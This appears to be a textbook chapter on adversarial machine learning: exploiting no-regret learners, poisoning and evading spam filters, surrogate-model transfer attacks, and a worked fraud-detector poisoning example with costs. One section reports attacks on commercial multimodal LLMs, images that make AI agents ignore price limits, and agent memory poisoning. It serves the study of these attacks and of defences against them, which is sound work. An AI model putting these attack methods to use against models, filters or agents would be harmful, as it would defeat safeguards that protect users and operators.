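Arora and colleagues give an extreme example in which a learner chooses left or right in each of $T$ rounds. The first round carries no loss. If the learner starts with left, both options have a loss of 1 in every later round, and if it starts with right, both have a loss of 0. The learner's regret is always zero because the two options never differ within a round. But a learner that starts with left loses $T-1$ in total, all of which it would have avoided by starting with right.

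*Policy regret* counts this loss. It compares the learner with a fixed option as the opponent would have treated someone who had played that option from the start. If $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ is the loss in round $t$ after the choices $i_1,\dots,i_t$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)\right]-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i,\dots,i)$$

The performative optimum makes a similar correction for the effect of a model on its own data.

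Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. For every learner, there is an opponent that punishes it forever for making its most likely first move. A customer who leaves for good after one bad experience has the same effect without being malicious.

They also describe an opponent that defeats EXP3 in particular. It runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that the learner will choose it. The learner drifts towards choosing all $k$ options equally often and keeps losing $1/k$ per round. If the learner had stuck to one option, the opponent's copy would have moved its probability away from that option, and the losses would have fallen.

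#### Opponents with short memories

Learners designed for hostile data can do better if the opponent eventually forgets the learner's past actions. Suppose two shops, the learner and a rival, sell the same product. Each earns 3 a week if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. The rival starts with the high price and then copies the learner's price from the week before.

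Whatever the rival charges in a given week, the learner earns 1 more by charging the low price than the high one. A low-regret learner therefore settles on the low price and earns 1 a week, while a shop that always charged the high price would earn 3. That shop would have an ordinary regret of 1 a week, because it could have earned 4 by secretly undercutting the rival. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and in this example it does not.

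Arora and colleagues' remedy is to hold each choice for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and give the learning algorithm only the average result. If the shop keeps each price for 50 weeks, the rival matches it from the second week on, so the high price averages at least 2.94 and the low one at most 1.06. The algorithm therefore learns that the high price is better.

For an opponent that remembers $m$ rounds, with $m<\tau$, the policy regret is at most

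$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

where $R(J)$ is the original algorithm's regret bound over $J$ rounds. The first term reflects slower learning, since the algorithm gets only one result per batch. The second allows for the $m$ rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent is still reacting to earlier choices. The last covers an unfinished batch at the end.

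With EXP3 and the best batch length, this bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. For two options, a million rounds, a memory of one round and batches of 50, the bound is about 42,000, compared with EXP3's bound of 3,100 on ordinary regret. The designer doesn't need to know the opponent's memory $m$ exactly, but the guarantee applies only if $m$ is shorter than a batch.

### Luring a learner

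A low-regret learner can also be predictable, which lets an opponent plan ahead. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls a learner *mean-based* if it almost never picks an option whose total reward so far is much lower than the best option's. Common versions of multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

In one example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. The value is 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round. The seller instead gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. The buyer learns separately for each value whether to take the item.

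| Value of the item | Gain per free round | Loss per round at a price of 1 | Takes the item until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | round $2T/3$ |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | the end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | the end |

The buyer keeps overpaying because he did so well by taking the item in the free rounds. Between rounds $T/2$ and $2T/3$ he pays 1 every time, which earns the seller $T/6$. After that he buys in half the rounds, which earns the seller another $T/6$. The seller earns $T/3$ in total instead of $T/4$, yet the buyer has almost no regret. When his value is 1/4 or 1/2, his gains and losses cancel, so he does as well as if he had never bought.

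The seller can take nearly all of the item's average value, here 1/2 per round, by offering more bids with carefully timed prices. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that the auction is unnatural because it relies on buyers who consider bidding more than the item is worth to them. If the buyer never considers such bids, the seller can still earn $7T/24$ in the example by lowering the minimum bid over time.

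There is evidence that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing are consistent with low regret. This makes the model relevant to real auctions, but it doesn't show that those advertisers use mean-based rules or that a search engine exploits them.

#### The same trick in a small game

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the problem also occurs outside auctions. In the following version of their game, a planner chooses the row and a learner chooses the column. Each cell gives the planner's payoff and then the learner's.

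| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the planner had to announce a fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture of the rows, and the learner then chose its best reply, the planner could earn at most 0 per round. Economists call this maximum the *Stackelberg value*. In any game where every column is sometimes useful to the learner, the planner can earn approximately this value per round against a low-regret learner by repeating the strategy that achieves it.

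Against multiplicative weights, the planner can do much better. In a million rounds, it plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second:

1. While the planner plays Top, the learner settles on Left and earns a total of about 50,000. Middle would have lost 500,000.
2. When the planner switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose 1 per round, and after about 50,000 rounds its total has fallen to zero.
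3. The learner then moves to Right, whose total has been zero throughout. Middle is now the best reply, but it needs the whole second half to make up for its losses.

The planner earns 2 in each of the remaining 450,000 or so rounds, close to 900,000 in all. The learner earns roughly zero, and no single column would have earned it more over the whole game, so its regret is near zero.

### A stronger guarantee

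In the rounds when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned it about 450,000 more. *Swap regret* measures this kind of missed gain. If $r_t(i)$ is the reward of option $i$ in round $t$, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(\pi(i_t))-r_t(i_t)\big]$$

where $\pi$ may replace each option with any other. The learner compares Right with Middle only over the rounds in which it played Right, so Middle's losses from the first half no longer count.

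Deng and colleagues prove that a planner facing a learner with low swap regret can earn at most a vanishing amount more than the Stackelberg value per round. Any column the learner plays often must be nearly the best reply to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds, so the planner could have earned about as much there by announcing that average as a fixed strategy. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which a planner can exploit it. A standard construction turns any low-regret learner into one with low swap regret.

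The protection may take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only $\varepsilon$ by making a choice that gives the planner 1 instead of 0. If the learner's average swap regret has fallen to $r$, with $r\le\varepsilon$, the planner may still earn $r/\varepsilon$ per round. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $r=0.005$, that is 0.5 per round, although the Stackelberg value is zero.

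Low swap regret is also not enough in games with private information or several stages. In the auction, the buyer's value is private. When it was 1/2, he would have done better to behave as he did when it was 1/4 and stop buying at round $2T/3$. Braverman and colleagues therefore modified the learner so that it also compares its earnings with what it would have earned by playing as it does at lower values. When the buyer uses this learner, no seller can earn noticeably more than by charging the best fixed price.

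The planner's advantage is less certain with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two low-regret learners in which the planner earns less than the Stackelberg value.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The simplest attack–defence game is *zero-sum*, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Deng and colleagues show that in zero-sum games, ordinary low regret is enough to keep the planner's long-run average gain from exceeding the Stackelberg value. The luring strategies above depend on payoffs that are not exactly opposed, such as those of a buyer and a seller.

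A planner can still make a profit that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, study how large this profit can be against a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. These learners have a step size $\eta$, which sets how strongly each round affects the next choice. If some of the learner's options are poor replies to the planner's safest strategy, the planner can earn on the order of $1/\eta$ by repeating that strategy while the learner slowly abandons those options. The planner can also keep alternating its strategy so that the learner is always responding to what worked a moment earlier. In most randomly generated games, this earns at least on the order of $\eta T$.

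The planner can therefore exploit a small step size by repetition and a large one by alternation. The best compromise is $\eta$ near $1/\sqrt T$, which leaves the planner a profit on the order of $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, the planner's profit over a million rounds is about 1,000 with $\eta=0.001$ and 30,000 with $\eta=0.03$.

These results assume that the planner knows the payoffs and the learner's rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers a planner who receives advice about the learner's algorithm, and notes that even the Stackelberg strategy can take a lot of computation to find. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) studies how random noise in the scores that guide the learner changes the planner's profit. It also cites a 2024 study of repeated contracts in which uncertainty about the number of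 rounds can reduce the planner's advantage. In the auction example, too, if the buyer leaves at the halfway point, the seller has given away $T/2$ items and earned nothing.

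## How much does an attacker need to know?

Keeping a model's details secret can protect it only against attackers who need those details. The attackers in the previous sections differed widely in how much they knew. Kearns and Li's adversary knows even the learner's internal state, and the planner who lures a low-regret learner has to know that learner's rule. Writing the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments required no knowledge of the model.

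*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) divides what an attacker can know about a model into four parts. An attacker can also get information from the model's answers to test inputs.

- **Training data.** Few attackers see the actual data, but many can collect similar data.
- **Features.** These are the properties of an input that the model uses. For a picture they are usually the pixels. For an email they include the words, which are easy to guess, and technical details that are harder to guess.
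- **Learning algorithm.** This includes the loss that the algorithm minimizes. If the software is open source, anyone can read it.
- **Parameters.** In a spam filter, these include the weight of each word.
- **Answers to queries.** Anyone who opens an account with an email provider can send test messages to it and see which ones arrive.

An attacker who knows the first four can carry out a *white-box* attack. A *black-box* attacker lacks some of this knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows only the features and cannot send queries. Other work allows unlimited queries.

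### Why assume a well-informed attacker?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Barreno and colleagues take a similar view of learning systems. They assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often some or all of the training set, which he might get by eavesdropping on a network while the learner gathers its data. They would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him. A defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

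Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fit a classifier perfectly. A cipher's key is a random number that the owner can replace at any time, and a good cipher doesn't reveal its key through use. A classifier's parameters are the nearest thing it has to a key, but they depend mostly on the training data, so someone with similar data can train a similar classifier. Every answer the classifier gives also reveals a little about its parameters.

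Overestimating the attacker can also mislead a defender about which attacks to worry about. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Marginean and colleagues (2018) criticize earlier research for making varied and possibly unrealistic assumptions about attackers. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by what he knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, and by which features he can change. When they limited the attacker's knowledge and control in these ways, an existing evasion attack became less effective. But StingRay, a poisoning attack they designed with these limits in mind, was practical against four applications and got past two existing defences.

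### Disabling a spam filter with a dictionary

The SpamBayes filter is a good test case because researchers varied the attacker's knowledge and measured the results. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) gives the attacker little control. He can send emails that the filter will train on, but he can't choose their technical headers, and all of them are correctly labeled as spam.

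SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$P(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam in the training data that contains $w$, and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate mail that does. If the training data has equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the score is the share of messages containing $w$ that are spam. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into a single score for the message. It labels the message spam if this score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is at most 0.15, and "unsure" otherwise.

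Suppose an inbox has 500 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds ten emails that contain every word the victim might use. Ignoring the adjustment for rare words, the scores change as follows:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| quarterly | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| a colleague's surname | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

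The rarest words' spam scores change most because the filter has the least evidence that these words appear in legitimate email. Many words in an ordinary email are rare in any one person's inbox, so a few attack emails can outweigh what the filter has learned about them.

Nelson and colleagues also worked out that the ideal attack email contains every word that exists. Adding a word to the email doesn't change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, so adding words never weakens the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's vocabulary can approximate this email with a dictionary.

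Barreno and colleagues measured what happened to legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages:

| Words in the attack emails | Delivered | Marked unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The dictionary had 98,568 words. The Usenet list had only the 90,000 most frequent words from an online discussion network, but it did more damage because it included slang and misspellings that people use in real messages. Even so, an attacker who knew only the victim's language kept a third of legitimate mail from being delivered normally.

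The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages are very long. In a test with 10,000 ordinary messages, 204 Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. Excluding extremely long emails from the filter's training data would stop this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues believe an attacker could adapt to such a rule, but they didn't test this.

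### Blocking one particular message

A contractor bidding for a job might want only to stop a rival's bid from reaching the client. He can send the client spam containing the rival's name, its products and its employees' names. This *focused attack* needs far fewer words than a dictionary, and the client's other mail still arrives, so the client has less reason to suspect anything.

How well it works depends on how many of the words he can guess. Barreno and colleagues tested it on 35 target messages, again with 1% contamination:

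| Share of the target's words known | Target delivered | Target marked unsure | Target blocked | Delivered after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% | 21% |

An attacker who correctly guesses 30% of the words already keeps most target emails from being delivered normally, although most of those are marked "unsure" and a careful user might still find them. Partial guesses work because the filter treats the words he includes as much more suspicious and the words he misses as only slightly less so. If bids follow a standard template, he may know a large share of the words before he starts.

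### Testing each message before learning from it

The last column of the table shows the effect of a defence called *Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI), which trains on a message only if doing so doesn't make the filter noticeably worse:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate quiz set from mail whose labels are known.
2. Train one filter on the training set and another on the same set plus the new message.
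3. Compare their accuracy on the quiz set, and repeat with other random sets.
4. Reject the message if the average drop in accuracy is far outside the range that ordinary messages cause. The 2010 experiments put the limit at three standard deviations from the median.

RONI rejected every dictionary email, whichever word list the attacker used. Their effect was more than five standard deviations from the median, so they were easy to tell apart from ordinary mail. But RONI rejected only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the second case, the emails that RONI missed still caused the filter to block 66% of the targets.

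A dictionary email makes the filter less accurate on almost all mail, including the mail in the quiz set. A focused email makes it less accurate on one future message, and the quiz set may contain nothing like that message. The detection rate for focused emails rises with the attacker's knowledge, because an email that contains more of the target message's words also overlaps more with other mail. To catch the rest, the defender would have to know which future message to protect, and the attacker knows more about that than the defender does.

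RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter delivered fell from 97% to 95%. But the share of spam the filter caught rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because some ordinary messages make the filter less accurate overall. Training took about a hundred times as long, although the researchers had not optimized their program. RONI may also reject a new kind of spam because it looks unlike the old kind, which would slow the filter's learning.

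Nelson and colleagues tried another defence, which adjusts the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" to fit the scores in the training data. Under a dictionary attack, the filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam. But with only 1% of the training data contaminated, it marked almost all spam as unsure, which leaves the user to sort it by hand.

### Learning a filter from its answers

A spammer who wants to disguise an advertisement looks for the smallest change that gets it past the filter. Lowd and Meek ask how many queries this takes if he doesn't know the filter's weights. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and each query tells him only whether the filter blocks a given message. They assume that he knows the filter's features, which they acknowledge is an idealization.

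The problem is easiest for a linear classifier whose features can take any value:

1. Start with the blocked input and change its features, one at a time, to match the accepted input. At some point the answer changes, so the feature changed last has a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature until the input is almost exactly on the boundary between blocked and accepted. Each query can halve the remaining interval.
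3. Move the feature a fixed distance away from the boundary, then measure how far each other feature has to change to return to it.

In the third step, the attacker learns the relative weights of the features. If raising the first feature by 1 means lowering the second by 4 to get back to the boundary, the first has four times the weight of the second. With 1,000 features and 20 halvings for each, the attacker needs about 20,000 queries. If the effort a change takes is proportional to its size, the evasion that takes the least effort alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

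Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the attacker can't approach the boundary gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's answer is computationally hard. But the attacker doesn't need to know this if he counts every added or removed word equally. He starts with an accepted message and finds the word changes that separate it from the advertisement he would ideally send. He then undoes one change at a time, or replaces two changes with one other change, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

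When neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. A disguise with fewer than half as many changes would need at least one change that lowers the score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The search would then have replaced those two with that one instead of stopping.

Lowd and Meek tested this on a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter, another common linear type, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. The medians in the table exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first useful word, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

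| Filter | Words the attacker tries | Changes in the final message | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random ones | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random ones | 12 | 9,000 |

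In the median run, the attacker's message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and in the worst run 50% more. Knowing which words were common didn't help, since random words worked about as well. A shorter word list reduced the number of queries by about nine tenths but required a few more changes. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email could succeed with far fewer queries.

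The proofs depend on the shape of the classifier. Blaine Nelson and others later extended the approach to classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region (one without dents). By contrast, Lowd and Meek describe a rule that accepts only two particular inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

### Attacking a copy instead

An attacker who can't query the target model can train his own model on similar data, design an attack against this *surrogate model*, and try it on the target. The attack *transfers* if it also works on the target. Demontis and colleagues explain when attacks transfer, using a calculation that holds approximately for small changes to an input.

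Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases, and let $\hat g$ be the same for the surrogate. An attacker who may move the input a distance $\varepsilon$ moves it in the direction of $\hat g$, because he doesn't know $g$. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If he had complete knowledge, the cosine would be 1. With an angle of 60 degrees it is 0.5, so he does half as much damage with the same change, or has to make a change twice as large. That is still much better than guessing. In a picture with 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.036, and it is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

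In the formula, successful transfer depends on the size of $g$, which is determined by the target alone, and on the angle, which depends on both models. Targets with a strong penalty on complexity have a smaller $g$. For nonlinear models, transfer also depends on how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training set to another. A complicated surrogate's loss has many small peaks that result from its particular training data. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may have no effect on the target, so simple surrogates often work better for evasion.

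In one experiment, models learned to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The researchers trained the target models on 5,900 pictures and the attacker's surrogate models on 5,900 different ones, using six kinds of learning algorithm, each in a simple and a complex version. The attacker sent no queries to the targets. Attacks built on the simpler surrogates generally transferred better, and they worked about as well when those surrogates were trained on only 20% of the pictures, or 1,180. For evasion in this setting, a small amount of similar data could largely replace access to the model. The main results were the same for a detector of malicious Android apps.

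Some targets had weaknesses that an attacker could find with almost any surrogate. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, one tree classified a picture as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed that tree's output by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust in the malware test, where the attacker could change only a few features and so left most of the trees unaffected.

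For poisoning attacks, the best surrogate was usually about as complex as the target, so the attacker has to find out or guess how strongly the target penalizes complexity. In some cases an attack built on a surrogate did more damage than one built on the target itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss made it easier to find a good attack. A researcher with complete knowledge of the target may therefore still miss the worst attack.

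### Transfer to closed commercial models

Companies now sell access to large models that accept both text and pictures, without releasing the parameters. An attacker can use open models to craft a picture and then send it to a closed one. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares an older method of doing this, M-Attack, with a new one, PRAF-Attack. Both are designed to make the closed model's answer match a target the attacker chose.

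| Closed model | M-Attack succeeds | PRAF-Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.4 would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with the older method. The newer method succeeded eight times as often, but it also used a more varied set of surrogates, which may explain some of the improvement. Success rates fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 but rose from Claude 4.6 to Claude 4.7, so newer models aren't consistently safer.

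*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested smaller closed models by asking them whether a picture and its caption matched. One attack built on an open model succeeded about 69% of the time against the two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% against the two small GPT-5 models. Succeeding on this task is easier for an attacker than making a model give a particular answer, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

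An attacker can gain more from using several surrogates than from having a good one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies pictures that lead AI agents to ignore a price limit. Pictures built using one of two open models fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Pictures built using both fooled it 41% of the time, and adding two more surrogates raised this only to 45%. If a change to a picture fools two different models, it probably relies on something they have in common, which the target may share.

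The attack in that paper worked best when the target processed pictures with CLIP, a widely used open image encoder. It succeeded 82% of the time against the standard version of CLIP and 39% to 52% of the time against three other encoders. The paper calls these figures preliminary, but they suggest that a company that builds its model on a popular open component gives attackers part of the white-box knowledge.

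Attacks written in text can transfer very unevenly from one model to another. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a study of attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents, tuned the attack text on GPT-5-mini and then used it unchanged on the larger GPT-5. With memory that searches stored text for relevant passages, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With memory that keeps past conversations in the model's input, it fell from 60% to 35%. With a memory program called Mem0, it fell from 85% to zero, perhaps because planting something there requires more precise wording. The zero is weak evidence that GPT-5 is safe, because the researchers expected an attack tuned on GPT-5 itself to do better. They did not test one because the tuning would have been too expensive.

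A low transfer rate also matters less if the attacker can try again. If each new picture had an independent 17.7% chance of fooling GPT-5.4, ten pictures would give him an 86% chance that at least one works. Real attempts may succeed or fail together, so his actual chance may be lower. He also has to be able to see which one worked.

### What secrecy is worth

Secrecy makes some attacks harder. In the experiment in Kenya, for example, ordinary rules performed worse once people knew the formula. But hiding SpamBayes's code would have done little to stop the dictionary attack, which relies only on the filter learning from words. The attacker's ignorance of a message's contents protected that message from the focused attack. So a company expecting competing bids would gain more by not giving bidders a standard template than by hiding the name of its spam filter.

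Secrecy hurts the defender too, because it keeps out researchers who might report a weakness. Lowd and Meek defended publishing their method by arguing that the weaknesses of current classifiers must be known before anyone can fix them.

Limiting feedback is a more direct defence against queries. Lowd and Meek's attacker uses only the answer "blocked" or "accepted", so hiding the filter's numerical score doesn't help, but limiting the number of messages does. At 100 test messages a day, the 119,000 queries against the maximum entropy filter would take one account more than three years. With 1,000 accounts they would take just over a day, so how well the limit works depends on the provider's ability to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. An attacker who trains a surrogate needs no queries until he wants to check the result.

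#### Answering at random

A defender can also make the answers unpredictable, for example by choosing between two filters at random for each message. Security services similarly randomize the times of their patrols. Choosing at random partly protects against a spammer who finds one message that a filter wrongly accepts and sends it a million times. If only one of the two filters accepts that message, about half the copies get through instead of all.

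Random answers also slow down an attacker who learns from queries. Suppose changing one word raises a message's chance of getting through from 40% to 60%. To detect that difference with 95% confidence, he has to send the message about 65 times instead of once, so an attack that took 10,000 queries would take 650,000. He can still average out the randomness if he has enough accounts, and he can look for a disguise that fools both filters, as the pictures built on two surrogates did.

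Switching between filters can lower accuracy on ordinary mail. If one filter gets 1% of messages wrong and the other 3%, using each half the time gives an error rate of 2%, twice that of the better filter. A defender can reduce this loss by using filters that are about equally accurate, but two filters trained for the same task on the same mail are likely to share many of their mistakes.

Lowd and Meek left open whether frequent retraining would make an attacker's knowledge of a filter out of date. Later experiments on transfer give some reason to think the knowledge will often remain useful, because a filter retrained on new mail of the same kind differs from the old one in much the same way as a target differs from a surrogate.

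## How can the risk be assessed, and a defence tested, before an attack?

Suppose a bank runs a fraud detector that it retrains every week on reports from customers. The detector sorts card payments into types, such as gift cards bought online at night. For each type, it calculates the share of payments attempted in the last 12 weeks that cardholders reported as fraudulent. If the share is above 3%, the bank asks anyone making that type of payment to enter a code sent to the cardholder's phone. A thief who has only the card number can't enter the code. Real detectors use many more features, but this one is simple enough to work through by hand.

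A bank can test its fraud detector on last month's payments, but this only measures how well the detector would have worked against the thieves active then. The detector also learns from the payments of everyone with an account, including thieves, and a thief who realizes this may behave differently next month. A designer can assess this risk in advance by calculating the most such a thief could gain or by simulating his attack.

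### Calculating the most an attacker could gain

Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed judging a learner by an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do to it. Kloft and Laskov later set out the method in four steps:

1. Describe the learner and the attack formally, including where the data come from, what each side wants, what the attacker knows and which data he can change.
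2. State the limits on the attacker, such as his share of the traffic or the number of false alarms he can cause before somebody notices.
3. Find the best attack within those limits, either by proof or by a numerical search.
4. Bound what that attack achieves, for example its chance of success, the number of examples it needs or how far it moves the learner.

They derived their limits on dragging a centroid detector this way. For the bank, suppose customers and thieves attempt 1,000 night-time gift card payments a week, of which 40 are fraudulent. The recorded share is 4%, so the bank asks for codes. A fraudster who knows the rule wants the bank to stop asking. He can open accounts, buy gift cards at night and enter the codes on his phones, but he can't change what other customers do or report. His best plan is to report none of his payments, because each unreported payment lowers the recorded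 share.

If the true share of fraud is $p$ and he makes a share $v$ of all payments of this type, the recorded share settles at $p(1-v)$. It falls to the bank's threshold $t$ when

$$v=1-\frac{t}{p}$$

With $p=4\%$ and $t=3\%$, the attacker needs to make 25% of the payments, or about 334 a week on top of the 1,000 genuine ones. For a type with 12% fraud he would need to make 75%, so the types just above the threshold are the easiest to attack.

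With a 12-week record, the attacker has to plant about 4,000 payments before the codes stop, whether he spreads them over four weeks or twelve. If the bank kept a year of data, he would need about 17,300, but his share of the weekly payments would still only need to be 25%. As with the centroid detector, a longer record delays him without raising the share he needs.

Once the codes stop, he can use stolen cards. The victims report those payments, which pushes the recorded share back up. To hold it at 3%, he needs about 32 more planted payments for every extra fraud, so 1,000 planted payments a week allow him about 20 frauds. If each fraud earns him €300 and each planted payment costs him €2, he spends €2,000 a week to earn about €6,000. If each planted payment costs €10, he loses money.

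That calculation assumes the fraudster wants to continue indefinitely. If victims take two weeks to notice a fraud and the bank retrains weekly, the codes stay off for two to three weeks after he starts. In that time he can use every stolen card he has, because nothing in the bank's rule limits a burst of fraud.

The bank could add a limit by asking for a code on a random tenth of the payments it would otherwise let through, and requiring codes for every payment of that type again after 20 failures. Thieves would get an average of 180 frauds through before the codes returned, however many cards they held. But 40 ordinary fraud attempts a week would produce four failures, so the codes would return about every five weeks even if nobody poisoned the data.

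### Simulating the attack

A mathematical bound may be out of reach for a more complicated learner. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, describe an attacker by his goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, and then test the classifier on data that he has altered. The steps are close to those in Biggio and colleagues' chapter on support vector machines:

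1. Choose the attacker's goal and write it as a quantity he wants to maximize, such as the share of spam that gets through.
2. State what he knows about the system, and which examples and features he can change and by how much.
3. Work out his best strategy under those conditions.
4. Build training and test sets that contain the simulated attack.
5. Train and test the classifier on them.
6. Repeat with a stronger or better-informed attacker, or with a different goal.

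For the fourth step, the designer treats the examples of each class $y$ as a mixture:

$$P(x\mid y)=(1-a_y)\,P_0(x\mid y)+a_y\,P_A(x\mid y)$$

Here $a_y$ is the share of the class that the attacker has manipulated, $P_0$ is the ordinary distribution and $P_A$ is the distribution of the attacker's examples. The stationarity assumption still applies to $P_0$. To make one example, a program picks a class, decides at random whether the example is manipulated, and draws it from a pool of real or simulated data. If each planted example depends on the ones before it, as when an attacker shifts a mean, the program must add them one at a time.

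Biggio and Roli call the result a *security evaluation curve*, which plots performance against the strength of the attack. An ordinary test score gives only the curve's starting point, where the attack strength is zero.

To draw such a curve for the bank, suppose there are five types of payment, each with 1,000 payments a week from genuine customers and thieves. The fraud shares are 3.2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 15%, which makes 382 frauds a week in total. The table shows what share of these frauds would trigger a request for a code if the attacker planted the same share of payments in every type.

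| Planted share of payments | Threshold of 3% | Threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 30% | 81% | 100% |
| 45% | 81% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 81% |

Both thresholds catch all the fraud in these five types when nobody plants payments, so a test on clean data would favour the higher one, 3%, because it bothers fewer honest customers. The lower threshold is better once an attacker controls more than about 6% of the payments.

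#### Three tests on real data

Biggio and colleagues applied their method to a spam filter, a biometric lock and an intrusion detector. For the spam filter, they trained eight linear classifiers on 10,000 emails, using two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes, and tested them on the next 10,000. All eight performed almost equally well on unaltered emails. Then they let a fully informed spammer change a limited number of words in each message. Every classifier missed all the spam once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, but some got worse after far fewer changes than others. The classifier that was most robust used the largest vocabulary, 20,000 words.

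The biometric lock checked both a face and a fingerprint, but faking one could be enough to get in. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the lock let in 0.1% of impostors in an ordinary test. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated these copies by giving the impostor the real user's matching score, which they acknowledge may be too pessimistic.

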